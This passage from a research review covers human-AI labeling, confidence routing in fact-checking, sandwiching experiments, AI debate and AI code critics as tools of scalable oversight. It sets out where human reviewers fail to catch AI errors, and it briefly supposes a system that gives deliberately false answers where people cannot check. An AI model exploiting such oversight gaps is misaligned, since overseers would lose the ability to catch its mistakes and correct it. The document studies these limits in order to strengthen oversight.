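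No group reread the articles without seeing an AI label, so some participants may have changed their answers just because they reread the articles. Rereading would not explain why most of the changes were to the AI label, or why longer explanations produced more than twice as many changes.

### Which disagreements disappear

Some disagreements are not worth recording, such as when two people mark the start of a fight in a video half a second apart. Whether the fight counts as abnormal behavior is more a matter of interpretation.

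Gutiérrez and colleagues, whose suggested segments cut the time for labeling surveillance-style clips by 23%, tried to separate the two. Over the pilot's 180 sessions, agreement between annotators was also higher with suggestions (0.67) than without (0.62), on a scale where 1 means identical labels and 0 means chance. Much of the lost disagreement was about timing. For events that several people had marked, the spread of start times fell by 27% and the spread of end times by 42%. The variety of labels hardly changed, falling from 1.18 to 1.17 for the type of event and from 0.64 to 0.60 for normal or abnormal. Annotators differed more with suggestions than without in how many segments they marked.

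The editing logs also suggest that people used their own judgment. They left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and switched the label between normal and abnormal on 32%. But they never deleted a suggested segment, so the model may still have influenced which events they considered.

This is more encouraging than the result for conversation themes, but the measure of variety pools all the time in a clip, so a clip that everyone divides into a normal first half and an abnormal second half counts as highly varied even though nobody disagrees. Real differences of opinion could also disappear without changing the measure much. Each clip had only about three annotators per condition, and Gutiérrez and colleagues say their results don't prove that all meaningful disagreement survived.

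### When convergence is an improvement

The organizers of a prescriptive project may want annotators' labels to converge. If the guidelines say that a comment attacking a politician's policies is not hate speech, an annotator who labels it as hate speech has made a mistake, and a suggestion that prevents the mistake improves the data. The case for standardizing labels on clinical notes relies on the same idea.

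Vague rules can also make mistakes look like differences of opinion. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labeled texts from 14 political science studies, using rules based on the published descriptions. Alpha among the three ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. For a task about references to an adversary's domestic politics, they wrote clearer definitions and added guidance on mixed cases. Alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 without any suggested labels. The three had already read the texts and knew why the rules had changed, so a new team might gain less.

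In the news study, too, much of the crowd workers' disagreement probably came from the lack of a shared standard. Two trained researchers, working independently with standard definitions, reached an alpha of 0.93 on the articles that had divided the crowd, although knowing how the team had chosen those articles may have helped them.

A project can therefore start by improving its rules and having people label a sample unaided. If a disagreement disappears, it was about the rules, and suggestions that follow the new rules may help people apply them. If careful annotators still disagree, the project should record the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. For example, if 20 of 100 texts clearly contain a theme, 70 clearly don't, and 10 are open to either reading, the theme appears in 20% to 30% of texts. They also found that language models disagreed about three times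 as much on texts that divided people, so running several models can help a project find the doubtful texts.

Another test is to give two groups suggestions from different models. If the guidelines settle the answer, both groups should produce much the same labels, but if people are anchoring, each group's labels will resemble those of the model it saw. Schroeder and colleagues' data would allow this test, since one group saw GPT-4's suggestions and another saw Llama's. In their published averages, each model scored 0.79 against its own reviewers and the models scored 0.62 against each other, which could happen if reviewers copied the suggestions or if both groups found the same right answers. Scoring GPT-4 against the labels that people made with Llama's help would distinguish these explanations, but it would miss mistakes that both models make.

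### Answering before seeing the suggestion

The most direct protection is to hide the AI label until the person has answered. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, did this at the language-learning company Duolingo, citing Schroeder and colleagues' results. Annotators judged what a short text reveals about its speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian, and saw model outputs only after making their first judgments. The labels are meant to help the app's characters say things that suit them.

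The AI labels were still useful as a second check because the models could flag some of the cases that earlier annotators had missed. Those annotators had rarely applied a label wrongly (precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels), but their recall was often only about 0.5.

Even with this precaution, the final labels were not fully independent of AI. GPT-4o had helped the team work out its guidelines, and a senior expert reviewed selected cases where a model and the annotator disagreed. Since every label was yes or no, correcting the annotator in these cases meant adopting the model's answer. Only the random audits could reveal a mistake that the annotator and the model shared. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it, which limits the problem, but such a review can still reintroduce some circularity. The project had one main annotator per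 language and did not compare its procedure with showing the labels first.

Answering first also doesn't stop people from being swayed afterwards. The participants in the news study and the students who judged knee X-rays with AI help had all answered first. After seeing the AI output, the students changed 12% of their answers on the indeterminate images and 7% on the others. Answering first still helps because the project keeps the first answers and can use them to score the model and measure the spread of opinion. The students' first answers were as accurate as those they gave in the session without AI, so expecting AI help did not seem to make them careless.

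Having annotators label before they see the AI's suggestion takes more time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labeled the emotions in short texts. They took about 50% longer without the model's labels than when they corrected them, and agreement was only slightly lower, so the project went back to showing the labels from the start. Reviewing the AI label afterwards adds more time. In the news study, the second round averaged 81 seconds per article with brief explanations and 97 with detailed ones, including the time spent writing a reason for the answer. Gao and colleagues do not report how much time their procedure took.

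When suggestions save no time, as with the conversation themes, collecting unaided answers takes no longer. When they do save time, a project can collect unaided answers on a random sample of items and show suggestions from the start on the rest. The sample must be large enough to score the model and estimate how much annotators' opinions vary, and the project should keep these answers separate from the assisted labels.

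## Checking the facts in AI answers with AI help

Factual claims, such as whether strawberries contain vitamin C, are easier to score than opinions, so researchers can measure whether AI help makes people better at judging them. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowd workers judge 1,918 sentences from AI answers, with and without an AI fact-checker. Accuracy was highest when the AI system labeled most of the sentences and people labeled the ones where its confidence was low. On those sentences, quotations from the web helped people at first, while the AI system's verdict and reasoning often misled them when the verdict was wrong.

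### Annotation that is also oversight

The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical case, the rater checks the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" in an answer about why some lakes are green. Three raters with training in fact-checking had labeled every sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label was the gold standard. The crowd workers, who had no such training, read the answer, researched the sentence online and gave their own label. If they said they couldn't assess a sentence, the researchers counted that as a wrong answer, so the scores slightly understate how much the workers knew.

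Labels like these are also a form of human oversight, since developers use them to test and train models. Sophie Bridgers, one of the study's lead researchers, describes the setup in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were in. The crowd workers were worse at fact-checking than the AI system, which was worse than expert fact-checkers. People who supervise very capable AI systems may also know less than those systems do, but they might have no experts to turn to. In this study, researchers can use the experts' labels to check whether AI help makes the weaker raters more accurate or only more likely to agree with the AI.

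### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, which the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It checked each sentence 50 times. On average, about 33 of the 50 attempts were in the right format, and the majority verdict among those became the label. The AI rater's confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed with the majority. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 attempts, the label was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

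The AI rater labeled 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual people averaged 75.1%, and the majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence scored 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI rater.)

For 280 sentences, the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human labels for these 280 sentences and the AI labels for the other 1,638 therefore raises overall accuracy by

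$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

to 89.3%. This is complementarity, since the combination beat both people and the AI rater, and people had to label only 15% of the sentences. The gain amounts to about 30 more correct labels.

The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences could be smaller. The exact value doesn't seem critical, since routing with a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI rater alone. When a later wave of people rated the same sentences, routing with the 0.62 cut-off again beat the AI rater.

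Routing by confidence can't correct mistakes the AI rater makes confidently. The published percentages imply that it mislabeled about 236 sentences, 125 of which people never labeled, so even perfect human raters could not have raised overall accuracy above 93.5%.

Later studies have had less success with routing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested it with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that ranged from general knowledge to detecting deception. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

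Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions. Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% of them correctly. On another 12.7%, Sonnet was wrong but the majority of unaided people were right, so a rule that always chose correctly between the two would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of people alone and AI alone. People and AI systems often make different mistakes, but a project can use this only if it can tell which is likely to be right. Jain and colleagues could, because their AI rater's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

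### Evidence with and without a verdict

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues tested what to show people who label the doubtful sentences. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI rater's output.

For a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, the search results would include a query such as "recommended daily value of vitamin c" and the pages it returned. The evidence would be quotations the AI rater picked from those pages, such as one with the amount adults need (40 mg a day) and one with the amount in 100 g of strawberries (58.8 mg). The reasoning would combine these into an argument that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The output ended with a verdict and a confidence score. One group saw two complete outputs, one with an argument that the sentence was accurate and the other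 with an argument that it was inaccurate.

The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences for five of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
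| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. A figure caption gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the results for right and wrong verdicts. The 71.3% in the first row matches the first wave's majority score only by coincidence.

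Only search results with evidence raised accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). Raters' accuracy rose by 8 points where the AI rater was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. Even when the AI rater was wrong, some of its quotations may have been accurate and relevant, and raters who hadn't seen its verdict could draw their own conclusions from them.

Adding the reasoning and verdict helped even more when the verdict was right, but accuracy fell by about 16 points when it was wrong, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Another group also saw the confidence score, which was never above 62% for these sentences, and over-relied too. When raters saw only the verdict, the drop in accuracy on wrong verdicts was not quite significant (p just above 0.05), so showing only the verdict may still be unsafe.

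The two opposed arguments made no clear difference, perhaps because raters ignored them. The arguments were twice as long as any other form of help, and the researchers had not trained the AI rater to argue both sides.

The evidence that full outputs mislead people (p < 0.001) is much stronger than the evidence that quotations help (p = 0.023). The p-value for quotations was the lowest from nine comparisons with the unaided group, and correcting for all nine would raise it to about 0.2. Raters who saw the quotations did significantly better than only two of the other assisted groups.

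Paying raters for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their labels were right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters with the same bonus on items where the verdict was wrong. The bonus was far larger than the one in Beck and colleagues' experiment, so this experiment is a much stronger test of whether money makes people check more carefully.

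The assistance did not save time either. Every form of it made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most.

People read evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI verdict on each of eight claims, along with two documents they could open with a click. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people followed the links.

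Some participants also saw a written explanation, which did not significantly change how often they accepted the AI verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. But only 55% to 57% of them opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without an explanation. Many people seem to treat an explanation as a substitute for the evidence. Everyone saw a verdict, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have helped.

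AI answers given without evidence can make people less accurate. Shi and colleagues gave some people three possible answers to each question, with short reasons, from a model that could not search the web. On a set of factual questions, these people scored 26.3 points lower in accuracy than people without AI help. The researchers treat this as an observational comparison, so the groups may have differed in other ways. One likely explanation for the gap is that people who were given answers did less research of their own.

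### Practiced raters and the 91.3% result

Jain and colleagues got their best accuracy, 91.3%, by routing the doubtful sentences to people who could see search results and evidence. Routing to unaided people gave 89.3%, and the difference is statistically significant. But it is not a fair measure of what the evidence added, because the unaided labels came from the first wave, while the assisted labels came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before.

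The second wave gives a fairer estimate because the assisted and unaided groups worked during the same period. Evidence raised accuracy on the 280 sentences by 6.0 points, equivalent to about 0.9 points across all 1,918. That is less than half the reported 2-point gain.

In a third wave, the researchers again ran unaided and assisted groups side by side, with raters from the same pool, now more experienced. Individual unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. The table shows third-wave results where the paper reports them.

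| What raters saw | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | not significantly different | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

In the third wave, evidence added only 0.2 points to overall accuracy, and the full output made raters significantly worse on the doubtful sentences (p = 0.004). The third wave's 90.3% is not strictly comparable with the 91.3%, because the round that produced the 91.3% had more ratings per sentence and a majority vote is usually more accurate with more votes. The 0.2-point difference within the third wave is therefore the better guide to what evidence adds for practiced raters.

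Jain and colleagues think evidence stopped helping because raters had become more skilled. This is plausible, since someone who has learned to search well needs less help finding sources. In the second wave, raters with evidence scored 73.3% on the doubtful sentences, almost the same as unaided raters in the third wave. Evidence may therefore have helped less experienced raters about as much as practice helped others.

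The apparently smaller benefit in the second wave could have other explanations. Better raters may have been more likely to return, and some unaided raters may have picked up good habits from using the assistant earlier. The benefit measured in the first wave may also have been partly luck. By a rough calculation, the change in the effect of evidence between the two waves has a p-value of about 0.3, so the study doesn't establish that the benefit shrank.

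### Choosing between automation, assistance and no help

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) presents a method for deciding which items an AI should label alone and what to tell the people who label the rest. In the first experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate, made without web access, of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

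The method relies on one curve, $V(x)$, which is the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see a probability of $x$. If the AI system decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability $x$ or $1 - x$, whichever is larger. The designer compares the two at each value of $x$:

| Probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the probability are right |
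|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI system when the probability was between about 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying its answer. The best policy is therefore to use the AI system's answer when its confidence is high and leave the rest to people.

The shape of the curve also shows how much to tell people. If it bends upward, exact probabilities are better than a vague summary, because people gain more on the clearer cases than they lose on the less clear ones. The estimated curve did bend upward, so people should see the probability. But it was nearly flat between 33% and 69%, so the probability should make little difference on the statements people would actually receive.

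The researchers then tested these predictions on about 2,000 new people. The score for AI alone is calculated from the AI system's probabilities.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI probability | 68.9% |
| People with the AI probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without the probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the probability | 74.9% |

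The predictions from the first experiment were all within 1.6 points of the results. Routing beat both people alone and AI alone, and showing people the probability on the statements they received added 0.2 points, which was not significant (p = 0.44). Where a project can't let the AI decide any cases alone, showing people the probability is more useful, raising their accuracy by 3.5 points.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The results broadly support this, although people without AI help did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI system also tend to be easy for people. The assumption doesn't cover quotations or arguments, which can be much more informative than a probability. When the AI system is unsure, a probability near 50% hardly helps a rater, but a quotation can still settle the question.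 This may be why, in Jain and colleagues' second wave, raters who saw evidence did better than those who saw only a verdict and a confidence score (p = 0.043).

### Too much reliance and too little

Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI's probabilities too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own research. When participants said a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. In an earlier study by Agarwal and others, by contrast, professional radiologists had a sound sense of their own ability but trusted the AI too little.

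People also put in less effort when the AI system was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. This had little effect on the quality of their own judgments, except on statements the AI system rated less than 25% likely to be true.

The same person can rely on an AI system too much on some statements and too little on others, so these findings are compatible with the over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' study. Suppose the system is right on 90 of 100 statements. Working alone, a rater is right on 63 of those 90 and on 7 of the other 10. With AI help, the rater is right on 79 of the 90 and 4 of the 10. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 83%, but the rater gets three more statements wrong by over-relying on the system and 11 wrong by rejecting its correct answers. Copying the system every time would have given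 90% accuracy.

In Jain and colleagues' second wave, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still gave the wrong label on 14% of the sentences where the verdict was right, and wrong verdicts led many of them to make mistakes.

Whether wrongly overruling the AI system or wrongly following it does more harm depends on how reliable the system is on the items that people see. On a statement where it is 90% likely to be right, the main danger is that people overrule it. On Jain and colleagues' 280 sentences, the AI system was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people, so following it was usually a poor strategy. Routing lets the AI system decide the cases where people would be wrong to overrule it. On the remaining cases, showing people evidence without a verdict makes them less likely to follow the system's mistakes.

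### As AI raters improve

The benefit of routing is the share of items sent to people multiplied by how much more accurate people are than the AI on those items. Both can shrink as AI systems improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the change without new human participants by combining their existing curve for human accuracy with new probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, which could search the web.

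| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case, with the AI probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best combination of people and AI | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain over AI alone (before rounding) | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

The share of statements sent to people fell by about two thirds, and the gain fell by more than four fifths. With GPT-4o, people were about 5 points better than the AI system on the statements they received. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they were only about 3 points better, because most of these statements were near the edges of the range where people have an advantage.

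With the newer model, having people decide every case would lower accuracy by more than 3 points. This estimate assumes that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. If they learned to trust a better system more, the loss would be smaller.

On other factual tests, people could correct even fewer AI answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of one set of factual questions correctly, while the human majority was right on 81.7%, so the researchers left that set out of the routing test. Shi and colleagues included only datasets on which AI models scored below 70% in screening. The share of questions on which people could correct Sonnet is therefore probably much lower in everyday fact-checking than the 12.7% in the study.

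Projects can also help their raters improve. In Jain and colleagues' study, routing to unaided people was 1.0 point more accurate in the third wave than in the first, a larger gain than practiced raters got from evidence. Training people might therefore preserve their contribution for longer than better assistance would. A project would also need to reset its cut-off whenever the raters or the AI system changed. People would need to check a random sample of the AI's high-confidence labels, since mistakes in those would otherwise go unnoticed.

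As AI raters get better, errors in the gold standard also make it harder to measure what people add. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol's answer differed from the gold standard. The gold label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 cases, and the model was wrong in the other 8. If that sample is typical, the model's true error rate is closer to 5% than to the measured 14%, and the 0.4-point advantage from involving people is much smaller than the uncertainty in the labels.

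## Reviewing answers beyond the reviewer's own knowledge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when their answers require knowledge that the reviewers lack. For example, a layperson checking an AI system's advice on surgery may not recognize the right answer even after finding the relevant pages. In several experiments, people who reviewed such answers did no better than if they had accepted every one. More promising results have come from AI critics that point to a specific mistake, which the reviewer can then check.

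### Testing oversight with sandwiching

Researchers who study this problem need tasks where they know the right answers but their participants do not. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses a task where the AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts do the task with the model, and the experts only score the results. If a method works when experts can check it, we have some reason to trust it on questions that no expert can answer.

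Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study had this structure, with crowd workers below the AI rater and trained fact-checkers above it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same three roles to software planning, where users with little development expertise direct a model that writes product requirements.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which people answered questions and could chat freely with a model from the AI company Anthropic. Some questions came from specialized exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult.

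| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, a result called complementarity. But each column includes only four participants. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task, who had scored 84% and 89% respectively without help, because the design doesn't suit people who outperform the model. Participants working alone had no web search. Everyone also learned the right answer after each question, which real supervisors of a more capable system could not do.

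### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the chat transcripts in *Confirmation bias*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong (p = 0.013). They were most accurate when they didn't consult the model at all. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

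That simple strategy could produce the whole gain. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 57, scoring about 57 overall. The table shows what happens when this person instead defers to a model on those 57 questions. The numbers in the first column are invented to match the experiment's results, and the second column is for a hypothetical better model.

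| | Model like the one in 2022 | Much better model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 43 questions the person knows | 34 | 43 |
| Right on the other 57 | 32 | 52 |
| Model alone | 66 | 95 |
| Person who defers when unsure | 75 | 95 |
| Model's mistakes that the person accepts | 25 | 5 |

The person contributes by catching the model's mistakes on questions they know the answer to. There are nine of these in the first column and none in the second. The better model still makes five mistakes, and the person accepts all of them. Better models make deferring more accurate, but the person no longer supervises anything. This matters most if a system is wrong on purpose, because it could give false answers where people can't check them.

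The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy. Hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers, even among people who questioned the model carefully. There was also no link between conversation length and accuracy on the story questions, whose answers participants couldn't have known in advance. Some participants asked the model for quotations and then found these in the story, so part of that gain probably came from checking.

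In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult two-option questions with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model was right 75% of the time when asked directly, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. Another group first read the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%. This was not significantly better overall, although the arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong.

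Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants still ended up with the right answer. According to the extended version of the paper, the model gave the right answer during 20 of those 72 conversations. In another 40, people noticed that the model contradicted itself, combined information from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong.

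### Twenty minutes of research per question

The main experiment gave reviewers more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. Participants rated their confidence in each option, read an answer from GPT-4 (June 2023 version), updated their confidence, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question without using AI. They knew the answers were usually but not always right.

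Half of the participants also saw about six research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. In one Lojban item, the two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" differed by one word. GPT-4's advice was to look up the two differing words first, then check the rest of the sentence.

Participants scored 74% without this guidance and 73% with it (p = 0.19). GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people who accepted all of them without research would have scored slightly higher. Because scores varied little, a rough confidence interval for the effect of guidance is narrow, from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 1, which makes a useful benefit unlikely in this setting.

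In the first of two waves of recruitment, people with guidance did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). In the second, participants earned an extra $15 for each right answer, and guidance made no significant difference. The researchers also changed the instructions for the second wave, so the bonus may not explain the different result.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 among people who saw the answers without guidance. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. The comparison is rough because the ten were not randomly assigned. It suggests, though, that the AI answers narrowed the skill gap by helping weak researchers,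 who could rely on GPT-4, and holding back strong ones, who may have stopped looking once they had a plausible answer.

### Confirmation bias in checking

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what a person already believes. After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat in distinguishing the two.

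Many participants treated a search that found no contradiction as support for the AI answer. One wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Some extra confidence after such a search is reasonable, but not much if the search would probably have missed a mistake.

For example, suppose a reviewer is 75% confident in an answer, and research turns up contrary evidence for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding nothing should raise the reviewer's confidence to 78%, while finding contrary evidence should lower it to 43%. Across many wrong answers, average confidence should fall from 75% to about 71%. The rise in confidence in the experiment suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing or misread what they found. Misleading web pages may also have contributed, which the experiment can't rule out because no randomized group did the research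 without first seeing an AI answer.

GPT-4's research questions were often unhelpful. For the 12 items that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was 55%. Every wrong answer had at least one useful question, but participants had no way to tell which questions were useful. People with guidance became as confident in wrong answers as people without it, and less confident in right ones.

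Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple forms of help, with two-option questions and lay reviewers, and that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. GPT-4 is also an old model. A current model would probably write better research questions, though its remaining mistakes might be harder to find.

### Expert reviewers

Experts know enough to reject some bad answers, but a convincing source can still mislead them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the AI system was right in 87.5% of the same cases (calculated from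 the published counts), so the doctors would have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI answer.

In 48 cases, a doctor had the right answer and the AI system had the wrong one. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. They judged the citations after seeing the AI answer, so some may have read a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Either way, the citations did not stop most of this second group from giving up a correct answer. Jain and colleagues' raters, by contrast, coped better with wrong answers when they saw quotations without a verdict.

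Experts don't always act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which researchers had deliberately made wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a planted error (21%) as after seeing a correct rating (17%). An expert whose own rating was already good may be right to leave it alone, so the catch rate is a better measure of oversight here than the revision rate.

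### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's false claims, including ones the judge would have missed. They often compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI adviser argues for one answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared AI debate with a single AI adviser on claims about COVID-19, using GPT-4o for both the debaters and the adviser. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with skeptical ones. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The 10-point difference in final accuracy was significant.

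The single adviser argued for the right answer only about half the time, however, because the researchers assigned its position at random. An ordinary AI assistant would choose the answer it considers right. From the published counts, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If they reacted in the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would be right in

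$$0.75 \times 84\% + 0.25 \times 37\% \approx 72\%$$

of sessions, which is slightly better than debate. The break-even point is an adviser that is right about 70% of the time. Recchia and colleagues make a related point about earlier experiments. As of their paper, they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that simply gave its own answer.

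Debate may still be worth using when a system can't be trusted to answer honestly. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

In a larger experiment, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology. A much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, acted as the debaters and the adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

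These results are weaker than they look. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged the debates. The confidence interval for their final accuracy is therefore roughly 47% to 68%, so they may have done no better than guessing. Their accuracy also started below 50%, so changing answers at random would have raised it towards 50%. A rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.24 for the 9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and the single adviser.

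Combining several people's judgments gave better results. When the researchers grouped the judges and took a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Discussion can spread one person's mistake to the rest of the group, so the judgments are no longer independent.

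Stronger systems may also be harder to judge through debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025) on four oversight games. Debate worked best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

### AI critics

A critic points to a passage and explains what is wrong with it, so the reviewer has one specific claim to test. Recchia and colleagues' participants instead had a list of questions that might not reveal any errors.

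In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an early critic of this kind. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques that people rated highly. Other programmers, with a median of five years' Python experience, also reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each piece. The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. This result is more impressive because the programmers who inserted the bugs had tried to choose ones that a critic would sometimes miss.

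The critic also flagged bugs that did not exist. Programmers who started from its comments often deleted some and less often added their own. Their reviews were more complete than those of unaided programmers and contained fewer false alarms than the critic's. But their reviews were no more complete than the critic's, so the programmers helped mainly by removing false alarms. Xu and colleagues' face annotators similarly deleted boxes that contained no face.

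In another test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second reviewer judged the problem substantial in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without a critic rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers similarly badly. Part of that difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

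The critic's comments are useful only if checking them is worth the reviewer's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put this into a formula for a later OpenAI code reviewer. If $p$ is the chance that a comment is right, $S$ the cost it saves when right, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the further damage from a false alarm, the comment is worth showing when

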